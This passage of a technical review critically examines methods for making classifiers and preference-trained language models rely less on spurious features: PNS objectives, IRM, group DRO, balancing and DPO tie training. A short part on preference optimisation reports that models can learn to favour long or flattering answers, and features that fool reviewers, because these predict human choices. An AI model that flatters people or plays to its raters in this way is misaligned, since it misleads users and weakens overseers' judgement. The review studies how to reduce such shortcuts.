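Wang and Jordan inserted a spurious feature into reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp. They labelled reviews with four or five stars positive and those with one or two negative, and randomly added the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" to positive reviews in the training data. The correlation between these words and the label was about 0.9. One test set had words added in the same pattern, and another had none added.

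A classifier that relied entirely on the added words would label every review in the second test set negative, except those that contained the words naturally. Logistic regression on word counts did well on the first test set and much worse on the second, and it ranked the four added words among the most informative. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy was about the same on both test sets, and its most informative words had more to do with the quality of the product or hotel. The added words are the only intended difference between the test sets, so this experiment comes closer to a direct intervention on a spurious feature than Wang and Jordan's other experiments on real data.

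The way the words were inserted may have helped the method. If several of them were usually added to the same review, they would be correlated, and the factor model could attribute them to C. CAUSAL-REP's penalty would then discourage their use. Repeating the experiment with only one inserted word would remove this correlation and show whether the method depends on it.

Wang and Jordan also used three existing collections with "counterfactual" test reviews. A counterfactual review is typically an original review edited just enough to reverse its sentiment, so the label changes while most of the incidental words stay the same.

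| Collection | Ordinary reviews: logistic regression | Ordinary reviews: CAUSAL-REP | Counterfactual reviews: logistic regression | Counterfactual reviews: CAUSAL-REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

CAUSAL-REP's accuracy changed much less than logistic regression's between the two kinds of review, partly because its accuracy on ordinary reviews was lower to begin with. On Kindle reviews, it scored 10.4 points higher than logistic regression on the counterfactual reviews and 23.2 points lower on the ordinary ones. In a mixture of the two, it would beat logistic regression only if more than 69% of the reviews were counterfactual. That threshold is 75% for IMDB-S and 32% for IMDB-L.

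Logistic regression could give each word its own positive or negative weight. CAUSAL-REP first compressed the words into a few weighted averages with no negative weights, which probably removed useful information as well as spurious information. A baseline with the same compression but no PNS objective would show how much of the change came from the compression and how much from the objective. These reviews contain no single known spurious word, so the results suggest that CAUSAL-REP relied less on incidental features but do not show which ones.

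### CCR and four known shortcuts in text

Zhou and Zhu tested CCR, which retrains the last layer of a text classifier, on four datasets with known shortcuts. In CivilComments, toxic comments more often mention characteristics such as gender or race. In MultiNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences are related, contradictions often contain negation words. The other two datasets add an artificial correlation to real reviews. Yelp reviews were adapted so that those with low ratings are in the style of Hemingway and those with high ratings are in the style of Shakespeare. In the beer reviews, the task is to predict the rating for palate, and an irrelevant comment about appearance or aroma correlates with that rating.

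The main comparison is with JTT and AFR, which also work without group labels. Both give more weight to examples that an ordinary network handles badly, and neither uses PNS. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | AFR | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Yelp, author style | 85.0% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
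| Beer, irrelevant comment | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

CCR scored higher than both JTT and AFR on every dataset, by 1.0 to 2.9 points over the better of the two. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, reweighting alone accounts for most of the improvement over ERM. CCR scored slightly higher than group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which use group labels, on CivilComments, and between them on MultiNLI. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, with one random seed, and copied the baseline scores for these two datasets from earlier work.

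An ablation on the Yelp data separates the parts of CCR:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 85.0% |
| ERM with the PNS term | 85.8% |
| ERM with the penalty on correlated features | 86.6% |
| Correlation penalty and PNS term | 87.0% |
| Correlation penalty and reweighting | 87.0% |
| All three | 88.7% |

The PNS term added 0.8 points on its own, 0.4 when combined with the correlation penalty, and 1.7 when combined with both other parts. The published scores are consistent with a worst group of about 240 reviews, since 204, 205 and 206 correct answers out of 240 match three of the scores exactly. In a group of that size, the gains would be about two, one and four more correct answers. A different random seed could easily produce changes that small. The results are compatible with a small benefit from the PNS term but do not establish one.

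Zhou and Zhu also tried to measure reliance directly by computing SHAP values for 200 beer reviews. These values divide a model's output among the words of the input according to how much each word changes it. The average size of the values for the irrelevant comment was about 0.0016 for ERM and 0.0002 for CCR, which suggests that CCR relied on the comment much less. However, SHAP values also depend on the scale of a model's outputs, so a model with less confident outputs has smaller values for all words. Dividing the values for the irrelevant comment by those for the text about palate would correct for this. The values also do not track worst-group accuracy closely. JTT's were nearly twice as large as ERM's, although both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 90.0%.

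### Tests that measure only accuracy on new data

PACS and VLCS are image collections for testing whether a classifier works in a new environment. PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. VLCS combines 10,729 photographs from four older datasets. Yang and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 network already trained on a large image collection, then trained it further on three environments at a time and tested it on the fourth.

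| | PACS, average | PACS, worst environment | VLCS, average | VLCS, worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| Best other baseline | 84.6% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 65.2% |
| CaSN | 86.0% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 64.8% |
| CaSN(irm) | 83.5% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 65.7% |
| CaSN(mmd) | 85.5% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 65.9% |

The worst-environment figures for PACS are taken from the results for each style, because the published column of minimums is wrong for most methods. For example, it lists 81.4% for CaSN(mmd), although that method scored 80.2% on sketches. Correcting the minimums reduces CaSN's best lead over ERM from 2.1 points to 0.9. The published PACS results for two baselines, MLDG and DANN, are also identical, including the standard errors, which suggests a copying mistake.

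No variant of CaSN is best throughout. The base version leads on PACS but falls below ERM on VLCS, while CaSN(irm) does the reverse. Choosing the best of three variants after seeing the test scores would exaggerate the benefit. More importantly, neither dataset has a known spurious feature. A sketch differs from a photograph in colour, texture, background and outline, so a model could score higher on sketches by recognising outlines better while still relying on backgrounds just as much.

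*PN and PS for individual words.* Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, apply PN and PS to the words in a review. Their method is also named CPNS, but it is different from the penalty for class-incremental learning. It first uses an ordinary classifier to find the words most strongly associated with each label. It then estimates how the probability of the label would change if each word were absent and the rest of the sentence, X, stayed the same. For a word that makes a positive label more likely,

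PN = 1 − P(positive | without the word, X) / P(positive | with the word, X)

PS = 1 − P(negative | with the word, X) / P(negative | without the word, X)

These formulas assume monotonicity. They also assume that, given the rest of the sentence, whether the word appears is independent of the labels the sentence would have with and without it. The method treats the words with the highest weighted sum of PN and PS as causal and the other candidates as spurious.

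Cheng and colleagues argue that this is better than ranking words by their average effect on the label. In a collection of Kindle reviews, the average effect of a positive word fell from 0.55 to 0.24 as the surplus of other positive words over negative ones rose from zero to three. "Excellent" matters less in a review that already contains "marvelous". PS can avoid this problem, but PN cannot, as an example with similar effects shows:

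| Other positive words | P(positive) with "excellent" | P(positive) without it | Effect | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Several | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

The final step trains a network so that removing spurious words changes a sentence's representation little and removing causal words changes it a lot. The printed loss would do the reverse because its sign is flipped, which is probably a misprint.

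Cheng and colleagues trained three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on one collection of food reviews, film reviews or short film comments and tested them on another. CPNS was more accurate than ordinary training in all 18 comparisons, by 2.0 points on average. It was about 0.9 points better on average than TarNet, a neural network that estimates the average effect of a word, and it scored highest of all the methods in 14 of the 18 cases. The comparison with TarNet is more informative because it bears on whether PN and PS add anything to an ordinary estimate of causal effect, and they seem to add a little.

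These results do not show that the models relied less on a particular spurious word. In addition, 79% of the food reviews are positive, compared with about 50% in one of the film collections. A model that always answered "positive" would score 79% on the food reviews, while the ordinary BERT model trained on short film comments scored 81.3% and CPNS 84.4%. Some of the improvement could therefore come from adapting better to a different balance of labels.

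*Unifying invariant and variant features for graph out-of-distribution via probability of necessity* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses PNS to select a part of each graph that is necessary and sufficient for the label. Its method, SNIGL, combines a classifier based on that part with a second classifier, fitted to the test environment, that uses features that vary between environments. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on six public benchmarks. The combination's higher accuracy is not evidence of less reliance on features whose relation to the label can change, because the second classifier deliberately uses such features. Testing the first classifier alone, on graphs with a known spurious part, would be more informative.

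*Seeking Necessary and Sufficient Information from Multimodal Medical Data* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies MPNS to outlining brain tumours. The study used four types of magnetic resonance image from each of 369 patients, 100 of them for testing. It tested all 15 combinations of available image types on three tumour regions, giving 45 comparisons. Results were measured by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes.

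Adding MPNS raised the average Dice score of the ShaSpec model from 74.21 to 74.30 and that of the DC-Seg model from 76.15 to 76.55. ShaSpec improved in only 22 of the 45 comparisons, and DC-Seg in 33. The researchers hoped that each type of image would carry enough information when others were missing, and the DC-Seg results modestly support this. The experiment measures only accuracy, not reliance on spurious features, because a missing image is not a spurious feature.

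The same paper repeats the synthetic MPNS test against a fairer baseline that already has separate prediction losses for its shared and specific features. With a spurious strength of 0, adding the PNS terms and the other parts of MPNS raised the distance correlation with the cause from 0.63 to 0.68 for the first input and from 0.52 to 0.65 for the second. This makes it less likely that the earlier gain came only from the separate prediction losses. But for the second input, the distance correlation with the spurious variable, which was pure noise, rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

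*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) to decide which of a language model's intermediate reasoning steps are needed for its answer. Removing unnecessary steps and adding missing ones shortened the reasoning without lowering accuracy on mathematical and commonsense problems. Researchers can check whether a step affects the answer by deleting it and letting the model continue, but this does not test whether training for PNS makes a representation less dependent on spurious features.

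## Experiments on other ways to reduce reliance

A PNS objective relies on a single dataset to identify spurious features. Other methods also use information from people, who record where each example came from, label its spurious feature, or supply a copy of the example with that feature changed. This information takes effort to collect, but it can identify the spurious feature in cases such as the original Colored MNIST, where even an exact PNS bound ranks colour above shape.

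### Environment labels: invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data divided into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation Φ and a classifier w that

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. As noted for CaSN(irm), this condition rules out colour in Colored MNIST. But checking the condition means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty:

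minimise over Φ: Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(v × Φ) at v = 1)²]

In this version, Φ outputs the prediction itself. CaSN(irm) uses this penalty, which is zero when rescaling the predictions would not reduce the loss in any environment.

In a simple example of the IRM penalty, label, shape and colour are each 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. For the rule "0.7 × colour", the slope is −0.07 in the environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time and 0.07 where it matches 80% of the time. For "0.5 × shape", the slope is zero in both. The colour rule has a total loss of 0.51 and the shape rule 0.75, so the shape rule has the lower objective only when λ exceeds about 24. The penalty squares these small slopes, which helps explain why IRM often needs a large λ.

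A zero penalty does not guarantee that a rule ignores colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example in which shape matches the label 90% of the time, and colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The penalised version selects a rule that works out as

0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour

If b is the average of colour × label in an environment, the rule's average squared output and its average product with the label both equal 0.5 + 0.331b. The slope is the difference between the two, so it is zero for every b, and adding environments does not help. When colour matches the label only 10% of the time, this rule has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the exact form of IRM. All three rules give the same yes-or-no answers, so the failure affects their confidence but not their accuracy. A rule of this kind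 exists only when shape is more than about 85% accurate, so the problem does not appear in the original Colored MNIST.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM has a more basic limit, the number of training environments. They distinguish invariant features, whose relationship with the label is fixed, from environmental features, whose relationship with it varies. If the input is a linear mixture of the two, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower training loss than the invariant one. Colored MNIST is an easy case because it has one spurious feature and two training environments. Photographic backgrounds vary in far more ways than the three training environments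 of PACS can cover.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant predictor on data similar to the training data and like an ERM predictor on other data. Its penalty is almost zero because it depends only on the training environments. If the correlations reverse in a sufficiently different test environment, the predictor's accuracy can be close to 0%.

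These theorems show how IRM can fail, but it sometimes does better. Arjovsky and colleagues simulated regression problems with ten causal and ten non-causal inputs. With only three training environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in every version of the problem. But the environments differed only in the amount of noise, which is a simple kind of variation.

On standard benchmarks, IRM's advantage mostly disappears. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other methods under the same conditions on seven datasets. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, and none of the other methods clearly beat it. Other ways of choosing the settings gave ERM averages of 63.8% and 68.9%, a difference of five points from the selection rule alone. IRM relies on differences in a shortcut's strength between training environments,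 and most of these datasets have no known shortcut that varies in this way.

### IRM on three kinds of text shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on shortcuts whose strength does vary. They used book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), news articles (four topics) and film plots (thriller or romance), and created shortcuts in three ways:

- The label produces the shortcut. They inserted a word that signals the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label in 70% of one training environment, 90% of the other and none of the test data.
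- A hidden common cause affects both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this cause 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always in the test data.
- Selection creates the correlation. For film plots, they kept mostly long romances and short thrillers. These made up 70% and 90% of the training environments, while the test data contained only short romances and long thrillers.

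Both ERM and IRM used DistilBERT, a small language model, with its weights frozen, and trained only a linear classifier on top. Like last-layer retraining, the experiment therefore concerns what the classifier uses, and the representation stays the same. These are the test accuracies in per cent, with ERM first and IRM second:

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
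| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM won all nine comparisons. On data with the training correlations, it lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points.

The top row is the most relevant to the comparison with PNS. Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels before they inserted the words, so the words carry information about the label errors, as colour does in the original Colored MNIST. Holding the causal feature fixed cannot reveal this kind of shortcut, but comparing the environments can, and doing so raised accuracy by 38 to 58 points here.

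The middle row is much less certain, because other results in the same paper contradict it. In the search for λ, ERM beat IRM on this shortcut at all four values of λ, on every dataset and at every level of label noise. For news with 20% label noise, at the value of λ used in the main experiments, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM 77.0% in the search. In the main experiments, ERM scored 24.4% and IRM 69.9%. The search averaged over two shortcut strengths, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The paper nevertheless states that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM.

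Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ by accuracy on data with reversed shortcuts. ERM was more accurate on ordinary validation data in all nine comparisons, so choosing by that accuracy would have favoured ERM. On noisy data with label-generated shortcuts, every λ from 50 to 125 gave a large gain, so the choice of λ probably does not explain the improvement. With no label noise, however, the chosen λ lowered accuracy on news from 80.7% to 73.3%.

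The paper also identifies conditions under which IRM should fail. If the shortcut is equally strong in every training environment, the penalty cannot detect it. If a hidden cause's effect on the label varies, there may be no stable relationship to find. When the label produces the text, a change in class balance alone can make IRM fail. Suppose a word appears in 80% of romances and 20% of thrillers. A plot containing the word is a romance with probability 0.80 if half the plots are romances, and 0.94 if 80% are. IRM would penalise the word as unstable even though its frequency within each genre has not changed. The main experiments avoid this problem by keeping the classes balanced.

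Two further tests used more realistic shortcuts. One task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, with gender as the shortcut. The researchers resampled the biographies so that the person's gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test data. IRM improved accuracy on all ten pairs of professions, from 43.4% to 78.8% on average. The gain was larger for similar professions, which are harder to distinguish using the rest of the text. Even with IRM, accuracy on attorneys and paralegals was only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

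The other test comes close to measuring reliance directly. In 5% of the film reviews used for training, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. They then tested each review unchanged, with the name that agreed with its label, and with the misleading name:

| | Unchanged | Agreeing name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
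| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

The misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy by about 19 points and IRM's by about 5. IRM's average combines a 14.8-point fall on negative reviews with a 5.1-point rise on positive ones, so the classifier had begun to treat Adam Sandler's name as a sign of a positive review. At λ = 50, the misleading name lowered accuracy by 13.4 points on negative reviews and 3.1 on positive ones, and overall test accuracy was 73.2%, close to ERM's 73.9%.

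In all these tests, researchers who already knew the shortcut built the environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that learns to divide the data into environments when none are recorded. ZIN still needs auxiliary information about each example, and that information must be related to how the shortcut's strength varies.

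### Group labels: balancing and group DRO

Group labels record the spurious feature of each example, so they identify which feature is spurious, which environment labels may not do. Group-balanced sampling gives equal weight to every combination of class label and spurious feature. In the earlier set of 1,000 dogs and cats with 95% matching backgrounds, the two mismatched groups have 25 images each and the two matched groups have 475 each. To balance them, we can either discard 450 images from each matched group or give each mismatched image 19 times as much weight as a matched one.

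Balancing would also solve the original Colored MNIST, for the same reason as CCR's reweighting: colour would no longer predict the label.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) focuses on the group with the highest loss:

minimise over h: max over groups g of (average loss of h in g)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applies this objective to neural networks and emphasises regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. Without regularisation, a large network can memorise every training example. The loss is then near zero in every group, so minimising the largest group loss changes the network little.

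Group DRO also needs groups in which the shortcut fails. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst error over a set of environments is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of their errors. In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time, so it predicts the label better than shape does under any weighting. Group DRO therefore needs a colour label for each digit in this case, whereas IRM needs only environment labels.

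Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that simply balancing classes or groups worked as well as the best existing methods, which are more complicated. Models also trained faster with balancing, and there were no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter much more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

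*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains how discarding data can help. It analyses classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, so only the most extreme examples affect the boundary. If extreme values are fairly common, a large group will contain more of them than a small one, and they push the boundary towards the small group. Discarding data from the large group until the groups are equal in size removes this effect.

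Group labels take more work when there are more shortcuts, because someone has to suspect each one and label it. Each yes-or-no feature also doubles the number of groups, so three such features and a two-class label give 16. If each feature independently matches the label 95% of the time, all three will be mismatched in only about 12 of every 100,000 images, and balancing the groups would depend heavily on those 12. A much smaller labelled set may be enough if researchers need labels only to choose between models or to retrain the last layer.

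### Edited examples and ties

Counterfactual data pair an example with a copy in which one feature has been changed. The label should stay the same if the edit changes only the background of a dog photo, but it should change if the edit replaces the dog with a cat on the same grass. Training on either kind of edit weakens the link between background and label. With the first kind, training can also directly penalize any change in the network's prediction.

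Recent work applies this idea to language models trained on human preferences. Each training example contains two responses to a prompt and records which one people preferred. Models trained this way can learn to favour long or flattering answers, because length and flattery also predict which response people choose.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, assigns each pair of responses a margin m, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse two ways a spurious feature gains weight. It may be more common in preferred responses, or it may be correlated with causal features and pick up some of their weight. More data from the same source does not remove either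 cause.

Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. Each response is labelled the winner with equal probability, so the expected loss is

½ [log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest at m = 0, where the model prefers neither option. The size of the training signal is ½ tanh(|m|/2), which is 0 at m = 0 and 0.48 at m = 4, compared with 0.018 for an ordinary pair at m = 4. Ties therefore give the strongest training signal where the model relies most on the spurious features, which is the opposite of gradient starvation.

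In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) asked which ties are most useful. They trained a model without ties, then kept the ties to which it assigned the largest margins, positive or negative. They also tried a method that uses more compute to estimate how much each tie would reduce reliance, but it was generally no better than ranking by margin.

Their synthetic data give each response a hidden quality q. Ten core features and ten spurious features are noisy functions of q in training, and both sets carry an equally strong signal. A simulated judge prefers response A to response B with probability

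1 / (1 + e^(−4(q_A − q_B)))

In this generator, the core features are the ones whose relationship with quality never changes, but neither they nor the spurious features cause the preference. The core features measure quality with some error, so the spurious features remain informative even when the core features are held fixed. A conditional PNS bound would therefore not exclude the spurious features.

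The researchers make a tie by keeping a response's core features and replacing its spurious features with those of a randomly chosen response. In a linear model trained on 1,000 comparisons, adding 100 selected ties raised accuracy from 71.0% to 80.2% on test data in which the spurious features were uninformative. Adding 100 random ties raised it to 77.1%, and matching the selected ties took about 300 random ones. Using all 500 available ties raised it to 81.1%. On data with the training correlations, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2%.

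The advantage of selection was smaller in a neural network that received a nonlinear mixture of the features. With 500 ties, selection scored 73.8% on the uninformative test and random ties scored 71.1%. The advantage was larger, about 7.5 points, when the spurious correlations were reversed.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on two text tasks with 5,000 comparisons each. In one, the model recommends a hotel, and seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, usually track the hotel's quality. In the other, people prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and the researchers usually inserted more blue diamond emojis into the safe response. They measured reliance as the average squared margin on held-out ties, which would be zero for a model that ignored the spurious features.

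| | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, accuracy with details reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, accuracy with details uninformative | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, reliance | 27.4 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Emojis, accuracy with emojis uninformative | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, reliance | 20.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

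The test with uninformative details matters because a model that had learned to prefer worse-looking hotels would also do well when the details were reversed. The improvement on both tests and the fall in reliance are good evidence that the ties made the model rely less on these details. On data with the training correlations, using all the ties lowered performance by 3.5 points in the emoji task and did not lower it in the hotel task. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed a similar pattern in a single run.

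The models in the table trained from scratch on the comparisons and ties together. Adding ties to a model that had already learned the shortcut worked less well. In the hotel task, continued training with all 2,000 ties raised accuracy on uninformative details from 73.4% to 86.9%, but measured reliance also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. Reliance may have risen only because longer training enlarged all of the model's margins. Dividing measured reliance by the margins on ordinary pairs would help to check this. Without that check, the higher accuracy is weak evidence that continued training made the model rely less on the details.

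Constructing good ties requires knowing which feature is spurious and changing it without affecting quality. This is easy for emojis but much harder for flattery. In a discussion of the post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, its authors agree that ties can be no better than the judgement used to find them. Ties chosen by careful reviewers can reduce reliance on features that impress only hasty reviewers, but not on features that also fool careful ones.

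*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method that cancels the average difference in style between preferred and rejected responses. Style can still gain weight through its correlation with factual content, so the second cause remains. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse, and that modelling ties explicitly avoided this decline. This finding may not apply to constructed ties, which differ only in features chosen in advance, because pairs that people rate as equal can differ in many ways.

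### Whether PNS adds anything to this information

The methods need different information and fail in different ways:

| Method | Information needed | Main assumptions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS from one dataset | Ordinary labels | Exogeneity, or a common cause that the input reveals | Keeps a spurious feature that adds information about the label |
| IRM | Environment of each example | Causal relationships stay fixed while spurious ones vary | Environments are too few or too similar, or class balance changes |
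| Balancing and group DRO | Spurious feature of each example | People have identified the important shortcuts | Misses unlabelled shortcuts, or has too few examples that break the correlation |
| Edited pairs and ties | A way to change the spurious feature | The edit leaves everything relevant unchanged | The edit alters the causal feature, or people overlook a shortcut |

With balanced groups, PNS and ordinary training have the same ideal solution in Colored MNIST. The observed difference becomes 0 for colour and stays at 0.50 for shape, so PNS favours a classifier that ignores colour, and the classifier with the lowest error ignores it too. A PNS term could then help only by making that solution easier to learn from limited data. There is little sign of this benefit in Yang and colleagues' test on SpuCoAnimals, where adding CaSN to group balancing raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.9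 points.

When environment labels are available, PNS still has to be combined with another objective. Colour has a larger observed difference than shape in both training environments of Colored MNIST, so maximising PNS separately in each would select colour. An invariance penalty, such as the one in CaSN(irm), is needed to exclude it. When edited pairs are available, researchers can train the network on them directly and have less need for PNS.

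These comparisons would be more convincing if every method had been tuned to the same extent. Yang and colleagues, for example, searched more settings for CaSN than had been searched to produce the baseline scores they copied. Grunenwald and colleagues tuned a penalty that ERM does not have, and did not compare against group DRO or JTT. A fair test would use the same network, number of trials and validation data for ERM, balancing, IRM and a PNS method, and would measure reliance by changing the spurious feature.

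The best argument for PNS training is that people often lack all of this extra information. Photographs collected from the web rarely come with environment or background labels, and people can't edit a shortcut they haven't noticed. A method that needs only ordinary labels would be valuable in these cases if its assumptions held. But JTT and AFR also work without group labels, and CCR's small lead over them is uncertain.

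PNS methods also have settings to tune, such as the penalty strengths in CAUSAL-REP and the minimum distance δ in CaSN. Settings that leave a model relying on the shortcut can have the highest ordinary validation accuracy, which is why Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found group labels so useful for choosing between models. Researchers who add group labels to a small validation set could also use part of it to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network, so a PNS method should have to outperform that baseline using the same labels.
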